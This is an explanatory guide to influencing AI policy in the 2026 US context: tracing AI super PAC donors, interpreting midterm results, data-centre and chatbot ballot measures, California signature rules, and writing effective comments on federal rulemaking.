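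Candidates who have served in a state legislature may have a fuller record on AI policy. Alex Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado all ran for Congress in 2026 after leading work on major state AI laws. Each had defended a specific bill against lobbyists, and voters could look up what he conceded to get it passed.

A new candidate has no voting record, so the best substitute is a yes-or-no question such as "Would you vote for a federal law that overrides stricter state rules on AI developers?" The two funding networks disagree most on this issue. "Do you support safe AI?" is less useful because nearly every candidate will say yes. Both networks support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, so a candidate who promises "guardrails" could side with either one.

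### Tracing who pays for the campaign

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. They mostly buy advertisements supporting or opposing candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

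Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal protections. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and it also has a committee for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. A related non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gift on elections. However, a gift restricted in this way can still free other donations for campaigning.

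Viewers could easily miss who was behind the advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on it. Groups on Public First's side had equally bland names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC.

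To find out who funded an advertisement, a voter can search the website of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes super PACs' donors and spending, for the name in the ad's "paid for by" line. If the main donor is another committee, the voter can search for that one next. Scripps News traced Think Big's money this way to Leading the Future and then to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Tech Influence Watch, a free site by the writer Molly White, does much of this tracing for AI and cryptocurrency money and shows whether each seat is safe or competitive.

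Donor disclosure has two gaps. First, money can come through a non-profit that need not name its donors, and each network has one, Public First Action on one side and Build American AI on the other (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Second, super PACs must report large purchases within 24 hours in the last weeks of a campaign, but the names of donors who gave after mid-October appear only in December, after the election.

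Even a complete list of donors is only limited evidence of how a politician will behave. Super PACs are not allowed to coordinate their advertisements with candidates, and candidates cannot refuse the help. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

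### Why the spending totals differ

News reports put the AI industry's spending on the midterms at between about $50 million and nearly $300 million. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes. The widest count, in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026), also includes other tech companies and online betting firms. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI with the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more.

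| Total | Who spent it | On what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $294 million | Crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting corporations | Federal elections, before the cycle ended | Public Citizen |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI companies | The midterms | White |
| At least $117 million | Leading the Future ($54 million) and Public First ($63 million) | The midterms, partly by the groups' own figures | NDTV Profit |
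| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only | Sledge |

The $117 million and $79 million figures are the hardest to reconcile because both cover the AI networks' spending through about election day. The larger figure probably includes spending outside House and Senate races, such as the Donalds advertisements, and perhaps money that the networks passed to other groups. The $79 million figure is the better one for the two networks' direct influence on Congress.

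Leading the Future announced that donors had committed $140 million, but Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift. The group finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

### What the money achieved

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Leading the Future put much of its money behind candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate (85% against 59%) is not evidence that it was better at winning elections.

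If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 38 wins from the first group and four from the second, or 42 out of 48, even if its money changes nothing. A network that backs five candidates with a 95% chance and 12 with a 50% chance should expect about 11 wins out of 17. These odds are invented, but the resulting totals are close to both networks' real records.

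White has described a "back the winners" strategy among crypto groups, which give fairly small sums to candidates who are almost sure to win. This earns the groups goodwill and raises their success rate. The side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the midterms. White counts $74.7 million spent on the losing side of those races, but more than $64 million of it was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, so the total is a poor measure of the results of AI spending.

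A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network supported them. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost. The losing candidates supported by Leading the Future included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Public First spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary. He later lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

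Four contests drew most of the attention.

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's frontier safety law, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target, but voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

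White told NPR before the vote that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future had mixed results if it meant to frighten those candidates. Brockman withdrew his $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose frontier safety bill the White House had helped defeat, attacked AI super PAC money and won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

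Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's frontier safety law, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First sent $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He was already one of the city's best-known politicians, and the seat was safe for Democrats, so his win is weak evidence of how AI policy or the money affected voters.

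Manny Rutinel unseated Republican Gabe Evans in a competitive Colorado district after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. Another committee, focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary. Rutinel's win is better evidence than Wiener's that a record of regulating AI need not hurt a candidate in a close race, although Democrats gained seats across the country that night.

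Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs with links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. White's figure, published the morning after the vote, was nearly $4.1 million, and reports of just over $2 million count only American Mission. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham already looked vulnerable. Donors often rush to help candidates in trouble, so her defeat does not prove that the money backfired.

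### Choosing between the primary and the general election

In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. The AI networks planned with this in mind. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to its contested races.

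Crypto and AI super PACs usually backed the winner in primaries, partly because some choices were easy. White found in *Election results* that they achieved their aim in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in primaries. Those 80 made up 91% of the seats but only 72% of the spending, because some of the most expensive efforts failed.

A voter in a safe seat who cares about AI should start with the primary and check its rules months ahead. New York lets only registered party members vote in a party's primary, so an independent in Manhattan could not choose between Bores and Lasher. Colorado lets unaffiliated voters choose either party's primary. California puts all candidates for Congress on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election, whatever their party.

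In a competitive seat, the general election matters more, partly because it helps decide which party controls the chamber. The majority party chairs the committees, and the chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing. Someone who votes for a candidate with a good record on AI may therefore also be helping a party whose chairs will block that candidate's bills. How much weight to give the candidate's record against party control depends on how close the contest for the chamber is and how much the parties differ on AI.

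### Following up after the vote

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new Congress and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. These majorities let them investigate AI companies but not pass AI regulation without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

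Investigations are easier because a committee's majority can summon witnesses and demand documents. Senator Ed Markey predicted a flood of subpoenas for technology executives, and Representative Greg Casar said protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for House Democrats. Lau and colleagues point to a tracker of such promises by their publication, Tech Policy Press. It covers AI companies, chips, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House.

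Congress has not settled who would run an AI investigation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents, but a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas.

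Constituents can use this period to hold members to what they said. They can start by looking up which committees their representative and senators sit on. Committees normally announce hearings about a week ahead, which leaves time to send a member's staff one specific question for a witness, such as how many serious incidents a company recorded last year and whom it told. Many committees also accept written statements from the public. Afterwards, constituents can check whether the committee obtained documents, published findings or introduced a bill, since a hearing that produces none of these may have achieved little beyond publicity.

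A letter about legislation should ask a member of Congress to cosponsor or oppose a specific bill and give the bill's current number, which changes when someone reintroduces it in a new Congress.

State politicians may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

Britain's experience shows the risk of relying on an election promise alone. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and it faced no equivalent of the US presidential veto or the Senate's 60-vote rule. It kept a promise from the same passage of the manifesto by making it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes, but safety tests of frontier models are still voluntary.

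## Putting an AI question to a direct vote

A ballot measure lets voters decide a single question themselves, such as whether to ban data centres. This avoids the main weakness of voting for candidates, where it can be unclear whether people voted on AI or on another issue, such as inflation.

Most proposed initiatives never reach the ballot. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) report in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that Californians have filed 2,152 initiatives since the state adopted the process in 1911. Only 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those that reached the ballot, so about one filing in fifteen became law.

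### Choosing the level of government

The United States holds no national ballot measures, so anyone who wants a direct vote on an AI question has to seek it in a state, county or city. About half the states let citizens petition for a statewide vote on a new law. A state measure can regulate what AI companies offer to anyone in the state, while a city measure mostly covers land use, local taxes and the city's own departments, such as the police.

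Local campaigns need far fewer signatures than statewide ones. Opponents of a data centre in Clarksville, Arkansas, forced a vote on its financing with 425 signatures on each of two petitions, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). Conserve Ohio needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July 2026 for a statewide limit on data centres, and in late June it postponed its attempt to 2027.

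A local vote is sometimes still possible after a state proposal fails. MultiState reported that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a bill that would have paused data centre construction until November 2027. Maine towns can still vote on their own pauses.

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million, and the European Commission only has to reply to it.

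The proposer must also choose between an initiative, which proposes a new law, and a referendum, which lets voters keep or repeal a law that officials have just passed. Residents who want to stop a particular project usually need a referendum on its rezoning or tax deal. The deadline for filing one is often only weeks after the council's vote.

### Drafting and legal review

An attempt to force a referendum can fail because of its subject or its paperwork. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of a data centre's tax incentives tried to force a referendum. City officials said the city charter did not allow one on tax incentives, and a judge agreed. In Marana, Arizona, campaigners submitted about 2,800 signatures against a rezoning, but the town clerk rejected them because the petitions did not include legal descriptions of the properties. Both cases appear in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related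 ballot measures, 2026*. A lawyer who knows local election law could probably have spotted either problem before anyone signed.

A successful petition does not guarantee a vote either. Residents of Mason, Michigan, submitted 700 signatures against a data centre ordinance they considered too weak. The council repealed the ordinance, so no referendum was needed, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting.

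The drafter must also decide how easily legislators can change the law later. In California, legislators cannot amend a statute that voters passed without asking voters to approve the change, unless the measure allows it. This rule stops legislators from quietly weakening the law, but makes it harder to correct mistakes or keep up with new kinds of AI.

### Counting signatures in California

California sets its signature requirement for ballot measures as a share of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The 2022 election drew 10,933,009 votes for that office, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*.

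| Type of measure | Share | Calculation | Valid signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 5% | 0.05 × 10,933,009 = 546,650.45 | 546,651 |
| Constitutional amendment | 8% | 0.08 × 10,933,009 = 874,640.72 | 874,641 |

These totals match the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. Initiatives filed after the November 2026 election will need a different number of signatures, because the requirement is based on the votes cast in the most recent election for governor.

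Press reports gave different signature requirements for a California chatbot measure proposed in January 2026. CalMatters (2026) said the measure would amend the state constitution and needed 874,641 signatures. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, a copy of the same story, gave 546,651. The lower figure is right because the measure is a statute. The official title in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) calls it an "initiative statute", and its text amends the Business and Professions Code. CalMatters noted that it had corrected the signature figure, so its editors apparently replaced the right number with the wrong one. A measure's official title shows which threshold applies, since it includes the words "initiative statute"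 or "initiative constitutional amendment".

Campaigns need many more signatures than the minimum because some signers are not registered voters or sign twice. Officials first estimate the number of valid signatures from a random sample. The measure qualifies if the estimate exceeds 110% of the requirement (at least 601,317 for a statute) and fails if it is below 95%. Anything in between triggers a full check that can take another 60 working days. One recent campaign submitted over 918,000 signatures, of which an average of 78.7% were valid, according to Ballotpedia. At that rate, a campaign would need about 764,000 signatures to qualify by sample. It would have to collect more than 4,200 a day to meet the legal limit of 180 days. Most campaigns on this scale pay people to gather signatures.

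Petitioners in a small town need fewer signatures but may need them from a larger share of voters. Wilmington, Ohio, required 1,122 signatures for a referendum, equal to 35% of the local vote for governor and seven times California's rate for a statute. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a data centre collected about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed.

### Winning the vote and defending it in court

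Klaus and colleagues note that voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no, and that many voters look at who supports or opposes it. A campaign for a measure therefore benefits from endorsements that people outside its circle trust, while its opponents may only need to create doubt.

A court may overturn a measure after voters approve it. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must get their approval before creating special tax districts worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to pay for roads and pipes for new developments. Business groups had sued before the vote. City officials said they largely agreed with the groups but had to hold the vote. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could later invalidate the result.

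State law can override a local ballot measure, and federal law can override a state one. The data centre industry has asked Ohio for statewide rules, which could reduce the power that city voters have just used.

### The data centre votes of November 2026

Data centres, which house computer servers, run ordinary online services as well as AI, but AI is the main reason companies are building so many. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review. Mother Jones reported that more than half of the measures began as citizen petitions.

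Other trackers gave different totals, partly because they covered different dates. McCauley counted 47 measures for the whole year up to 13 November, 46 of them limiting data centres. That count includes earlier votes, such as the June vote in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, which produced California's first voter-approved ban.

Trackers also differ on what counts as one measure. WOWO, an Indiana radio station, reported that 18 Ohio communities voted on limits, while Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 21 restrictions there. Wilmington voted separately on four zoning changes, so counting each one would raise the total from 18 to 21. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, listed 45 measures, five of which had no results yet.

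The measures varied. Some were outright bans, like the one that nearly 77% of voters approved in Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Nine Ohio communities adopted versions of Conserve Ohio's proposal, which would ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The limit is meant to keep out the largest data centres while allowing ordinary ones. A campus planned in Port Washington for OpenAI and Oracle would need about 3.5 gigawatts, or 140 times the limit. Critics say that power demand is hard to measure and that the 25-megawatt limit relies on outdated averages.

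Other measures limit data centres for a set time. A 180-day pause gives officials time to write rules. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, must now approve any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where a developer has proposed an $8 billion data centre campus. The village of Perry, Ohio, instead requires developers to meet financial obligations tied to the jobs and tax revenue they promise, and those who take tax breaks must also accept limits on size, noise and environmental damage. According to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), the industry prefers Perry's approach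 to a ban.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected an extra review step for industrial projects, including data centres. This is weak evidence that they wanted a data centre, since some may have thought the existing review was enough.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, passed a ban by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, removing them before their terms ended. The three had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. A recall punishes officials for a decision and may make their successors more careful, but it does not by itself cancel the decision.

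Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigned for the limits, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in that figure, and it is unclear what spending the figure includes. Still, results this lopsided suggest that money did not decide these votes.

### Why a ban may not stop a project

Once a project has gone far enough, vested rights let its developer finish it under the old rules even if voters then ban similar projects. In some states, filing the application is enough, while others require a permit and substantial spending or construction.

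Residents therefore have most power before officials approve anything, or during the short period when a referendum can overturn the approval. Coweta County, Georgia, will hold such a referendum on 12 January 2027. More than 11,000 people signed a petition for a vote on repealing the rezoning for Project Sail, a $17 billion data centre campus, and banning all other data centres in the county, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026). If voters repeal the rezoning, a court may have to decide whether the developer's rights have already vested.

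Local bans have so far had little effect on total construction. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 of them had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that. This count leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight, though a company that loses one site can often find another. It also came too early to include any effect of the November votes.

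Limits can even help some data centre owners. According to National Law Review, sites that already have approvals and power are likely to become more valuable because they will face less new competition.

### The case for data centres, and the vote in Clarksville

The industry mainly argues that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says communities that reject them could miss out on both. His colleague Brad Tietz blames some of the opposition on misinformation and hopes to persuade Ohio towns to remove their bans. Diorio and Tietz also say the industry must do more to earn trust.

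On 1 December, about 65% of some 1,006 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved financing for a $6.6 billion data centre, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The city can now issue up to $55 billion in bonds, which the developer, Serverfarm, must repay, and the project gets 65% off its property tax for 30 years.

A state representative who supports the project said it would create more than 200 permanent jobs. At 200 jobs, the investment comes to about $33 million per job, so employment is a weaker argument than the project's size suggests. Construction would also employ thousands of people temporarily. Tax revenue is a better argument because, even with the discount, Serverfarm will owe 35% of the normal property tax on very expensive buildings and equipment, which could be a lot of money for a small town.

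The vote does not show that Clarksville would have approved building the data centre, because construction had already begun and the question was about financing. Serverfarm had also given $150,000 to the local school district. Debra Hobbs, who helped get the question onto the ballot, thought the company's local spending had won people over, but she still believed the city could have negotiated a better deal.

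Two more votes are due in December. Hollis, Maine, will vote on 8 December on a 180-day pause, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on 15 December on whether to ban data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

### Whether a data centre vote is a vote on AI

A data centre measure controls land, electricity and water, but not what an AI model does. A chatbot trained in Texas works just as well in Piqua, and Piqua's ban gives residents no information about the chatbot and no power to change it.

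Most opponents of data centres do not seem to be voting on AI models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 US adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Harm to the environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15% and utility bills by 10%, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. Angela Huffman, who organised the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI itself.

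Defenders of these votes can reply that residents should use the power they have. Nobody in Upper Sandusky can vote on how Meta or OpenAI tests a model, but AI companies need local permission for their buildings. A refusal delays a company, costs it money, and gets the attention of politicians who have ignored polls.

The companies' response to the November votes gives this argument some support. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and infrastructure for its data centres. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, published a "Good Actor Pledge" covering transparency, power, water and local jobs. These promises are voluntary, and they address the complaints voters made. Neither promise, as reported, includes safer models or outside testing. Data centre votes seem to be a good way for a town to get better terms, but there is little sign so far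 that they influence how companies develop AI.

That could change if large states adopted limits. Conserve Ohio is aiming for a statewide vote in 2027, and campaigners have filed a data centre initiative in Massachusetts. With fewer alternative sites, a refusal would cost companies more, although they could still build in other states or abroad.

### OpenAI, Common Sense Media and the chatbot initiatives

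State ballot measures can regulate AI products directly, and two rival proposals in California would have done so. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, had sponsored a bill to restrict children's use of chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and the group filed an initiative with similar rules later that month. The initiative would have banned children from using certain companion chatbots and banned smartphones in schools.

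OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December. It largely repeated existing law, which required chatbot companies to have a plan for users who mention suicide and to remind users that they are talking to AI.

Under each proposal, if both passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. If 55% of voters had approved the stricter measure and 58% the milder one, the stricter measure would not have taken effect despite its majority. A company can therefore use a mild rival measure to defeat a strict one without persuading anyone to vote against it. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to do this.

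In January 2026, the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It kept age checks, parental controls and independent audits, but dropped the smartphone ban and a ban on children using chatbots capable of sexual conversation. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said they had joined forces "rather than confuse voters with competing measures".

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) supports some of the critics' complaints. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was deliberate. The full audit reports would have been secret, but the state would have published summaries. The measure defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which leaves out a child who becomes depressed or dependent on a chatbot.

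In March, a coalition of child-safety and technology groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined the coalition, objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules. Steve Padilla, a state senator who wrote California's earlier chatbot law, called the merger a breakthrough but preferred a bill because the public could comment on it at hearings.

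The campaign was also short of time. The state issued the official title on 10 February and recommended submitting signatures by 17 April, which left 66 days instead of the usual 180. The measure did not reach the November ballot.

The legislature passed its own bill, SB 1119, at the end of August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Supporters call it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describe the final rules, which are stricter in several ways than those in the merged initiative.

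| | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits for children | Parents could set them | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Memory of past chats | Parents could control it | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
| Enforcing the new duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general, and families harmed by some violations |
| Later changes by legislators | Two-thirds of each house, and only to further its purposes | Ordinary majority |

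The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, well over two-thirds in both. If voters had passed the initiative, legislators might therefore have been able to strengthen it later, but they would have needed the same broad agreement every time, and a court could have rejected changes that did not fit the initiative's original purposes.

OpenAI had lobbied against Common Sense Media's earlier bill, but it supported this one. The threat of a ballot measure may have helped change its position, and California makes this kind of bargaining easier by letting proposers withdraw an initiative if legislators offer a compromise. In O'Leary's *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), the company presented the bill as building on its work on the initiative. But OpenAI also faced lawsuits from several families and was changing its approach to state laws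 generally, so it is impossible to say how much the initiative contributed.

Companies still had a large part in writing the law. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. She writes that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. But according to National Law Review, the law still requires companion chatbot operators that ban children to check users' ages and explain publicly how they do it.

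### One man's proposals for an AI commission

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, went further than either organisation. In December 2025 he filed two initiatives written with help from chatbots. One would have created a state commission to license AI companies' capabilities, audit the companies and refuse permission for more powerful systems. The other would have required AI companies to get state approval for their plans to benefit the public. Both would have given public bodies power over AI development itself, which a data centre ban would not.

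OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, one of its main competitors. His mother was a friend of an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI asked California's campaign finance regulator to investigate him. Oldham said the connections were coincidental and that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had nothing to do with them.

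Oldham withdrew both, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist. The claim of intimidation is his own, and voters do have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a competitor is secretly behind a ballot measure. But Oldham had not begun a serious campaign, which would have required hundreds of thousands of signatures that typically cost millions of dollars to collect. He said he only wanted to raise awareness. An investigation is a much heavier burden for someone in his position than for a company with its own lawyers.

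California charges $2,000 to file an initiative, so almost anyone can start one. However, the proposer's name becomes public immediately. Someone planning a measure that would cost AI companies money should find a lawyer and an organisation willing to support it before filing, and should disclose any ties to the industry before an opponent finds them.

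## Taking part in consultations and public hearings

People can try to influence an AI rule by writing to the officials drafting it. In the United States, anyone can comment for free, and federal agencies must address the serious points raised before they finish most binding rules. Agencies also send out similar-looking invitations to comment where they have no such duty, so it helps to check which kind an invitation is before replying.

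### What an agency owes the people who comment

Congress usually writes laws in broad terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details with binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally makes a rule by notice and comment. It publishes the proposed text in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and often gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. Most people comment through the website Regulations.gov, where each proposal has its own docket number. The agency must consider the comments and explain its reasons when it publishes a final rule.

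Courts enforce this duty. Judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They often check closely for errors of fact or logic (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of federal rulemaking, courts also interpret the Act as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments. Roughly speaking, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, could change the agency's decision.

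The agency must respond to significant points raised in comments, but it does not have to agree with them or reply to each person. One paragraph in the final rule can answer a thousand comments that make the same point. If the agency ignores a significant point, someone has to sue to enforce the duty, and a court that finds a fault may only send the rule back for a better explanation. Companies can sue on the same grounds, so an unanswered objection puts a strict AI rule at as much risk as a weak one. Courts generally refuse to hear objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so it is worth raising an objection even when the agency seems certain to reject it.

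### Invitations that carry no duty to answer

In a request for information, an agency asks the public for facts and opinions, usually before it has proposed anything. The agency does not have to act on the replies, and there is no final rule for a court to set aside. Replying can still be worthwhile, because officials may be easier to persuade before they publish a draft.

Policy statements are also exempt from notice and comment, since they do not bind anyone. In March 2026 the think tank TechFreedom urged the FTC to take comments anyway on its planned statement about state AI laws. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's view that comments give agencies fuller information and lead to better decisions. The FTC did invite comments, due by 31 July, and the privacy group EPIC argued in its comment that the agency had no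 authority to override state law. The FTC would have to respond to EPIC's argument if it were making a rule, but it has no legal duty to do so for a policy statement.

The line marked "Action" near the top of a Federal Register notice is the quickest way to tell these invitations apart. It normally reads "proposed rule", "request for information" or something similar.

### Writing a comment that is hard to ignore

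Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule on the software that landlords use to screen tenants, and section 4(b) gives rejected tenants five working days to correct mistakes in their data. One person writes that AI screening is unfair and that the agency should protect renters. A housing adviser sends this instead:

> Section 4(b) gives tenants five working days to correct an error. Last year our office helped 60 tenants whose reports listed evictions that a court had dismissed. In 45 of those cases, the court took more than five working days to send proof. Please start the five days when the tenant receives the court's record. If you keep the present wording, please explain how these tenants could meet the deadline.

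The agency can answer the first letter by saying that it shares the concern. The adviser's letter (which is invented, like the rule) is harder to dismiss because it names the section, supplies figures that the agency probably lacks and offers wording that officials could copy. The agency might have a good reason to refuse, perhaps that landlords cannot keep a flat empty for weeks, but it would have to give that reason. If it did not, a tenants' group could point out the omission to a judge.

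Officials seem to value this kind of comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents in a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials valued data and technical recommendations.

An ordinary person's best chance of influencing a rule may be to raise a narrow point that professionals have missed. Spangher and colleagues found that half of the provisions that received comments received only one or two. Industry and law firms concentrate on subjects that agencies must address. Economic costs and benefits are the main subject of 63% of industry comments, and legal questions are the main subject of 67% of law firms' comments. Individuals' comments cover many more subjects, which makes them harder for an agency to deal with systematically.

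Individuals also tend to cite less evidence. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses, while universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses. The sample excludes submissions shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so the gap among all commenters is probably wider. Commenters can also cite papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. These preprints made up 42% of the research citations.

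A chatbot can help draft a comment but may soften its message. Spangher and colleagues used five AI models to write comments on 558 proposed rules and compared the results with real comments. Only 5% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's points. Comments from most models agreed most often with those from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is now well behind the leading models. People who supply their own experience and figures should also get a better draft, but anyone who wants a proposal withdrawn should still check that the draft includes that request.

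### How often comments change rules

Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies. When an agency rewrote a provision, 11% of the comments on it contained wording that the agency used in the final text. The figure was 26% for newly added provisions. An AI model identified the matches, and people who checked a sample agreed with 80% of those they checked.

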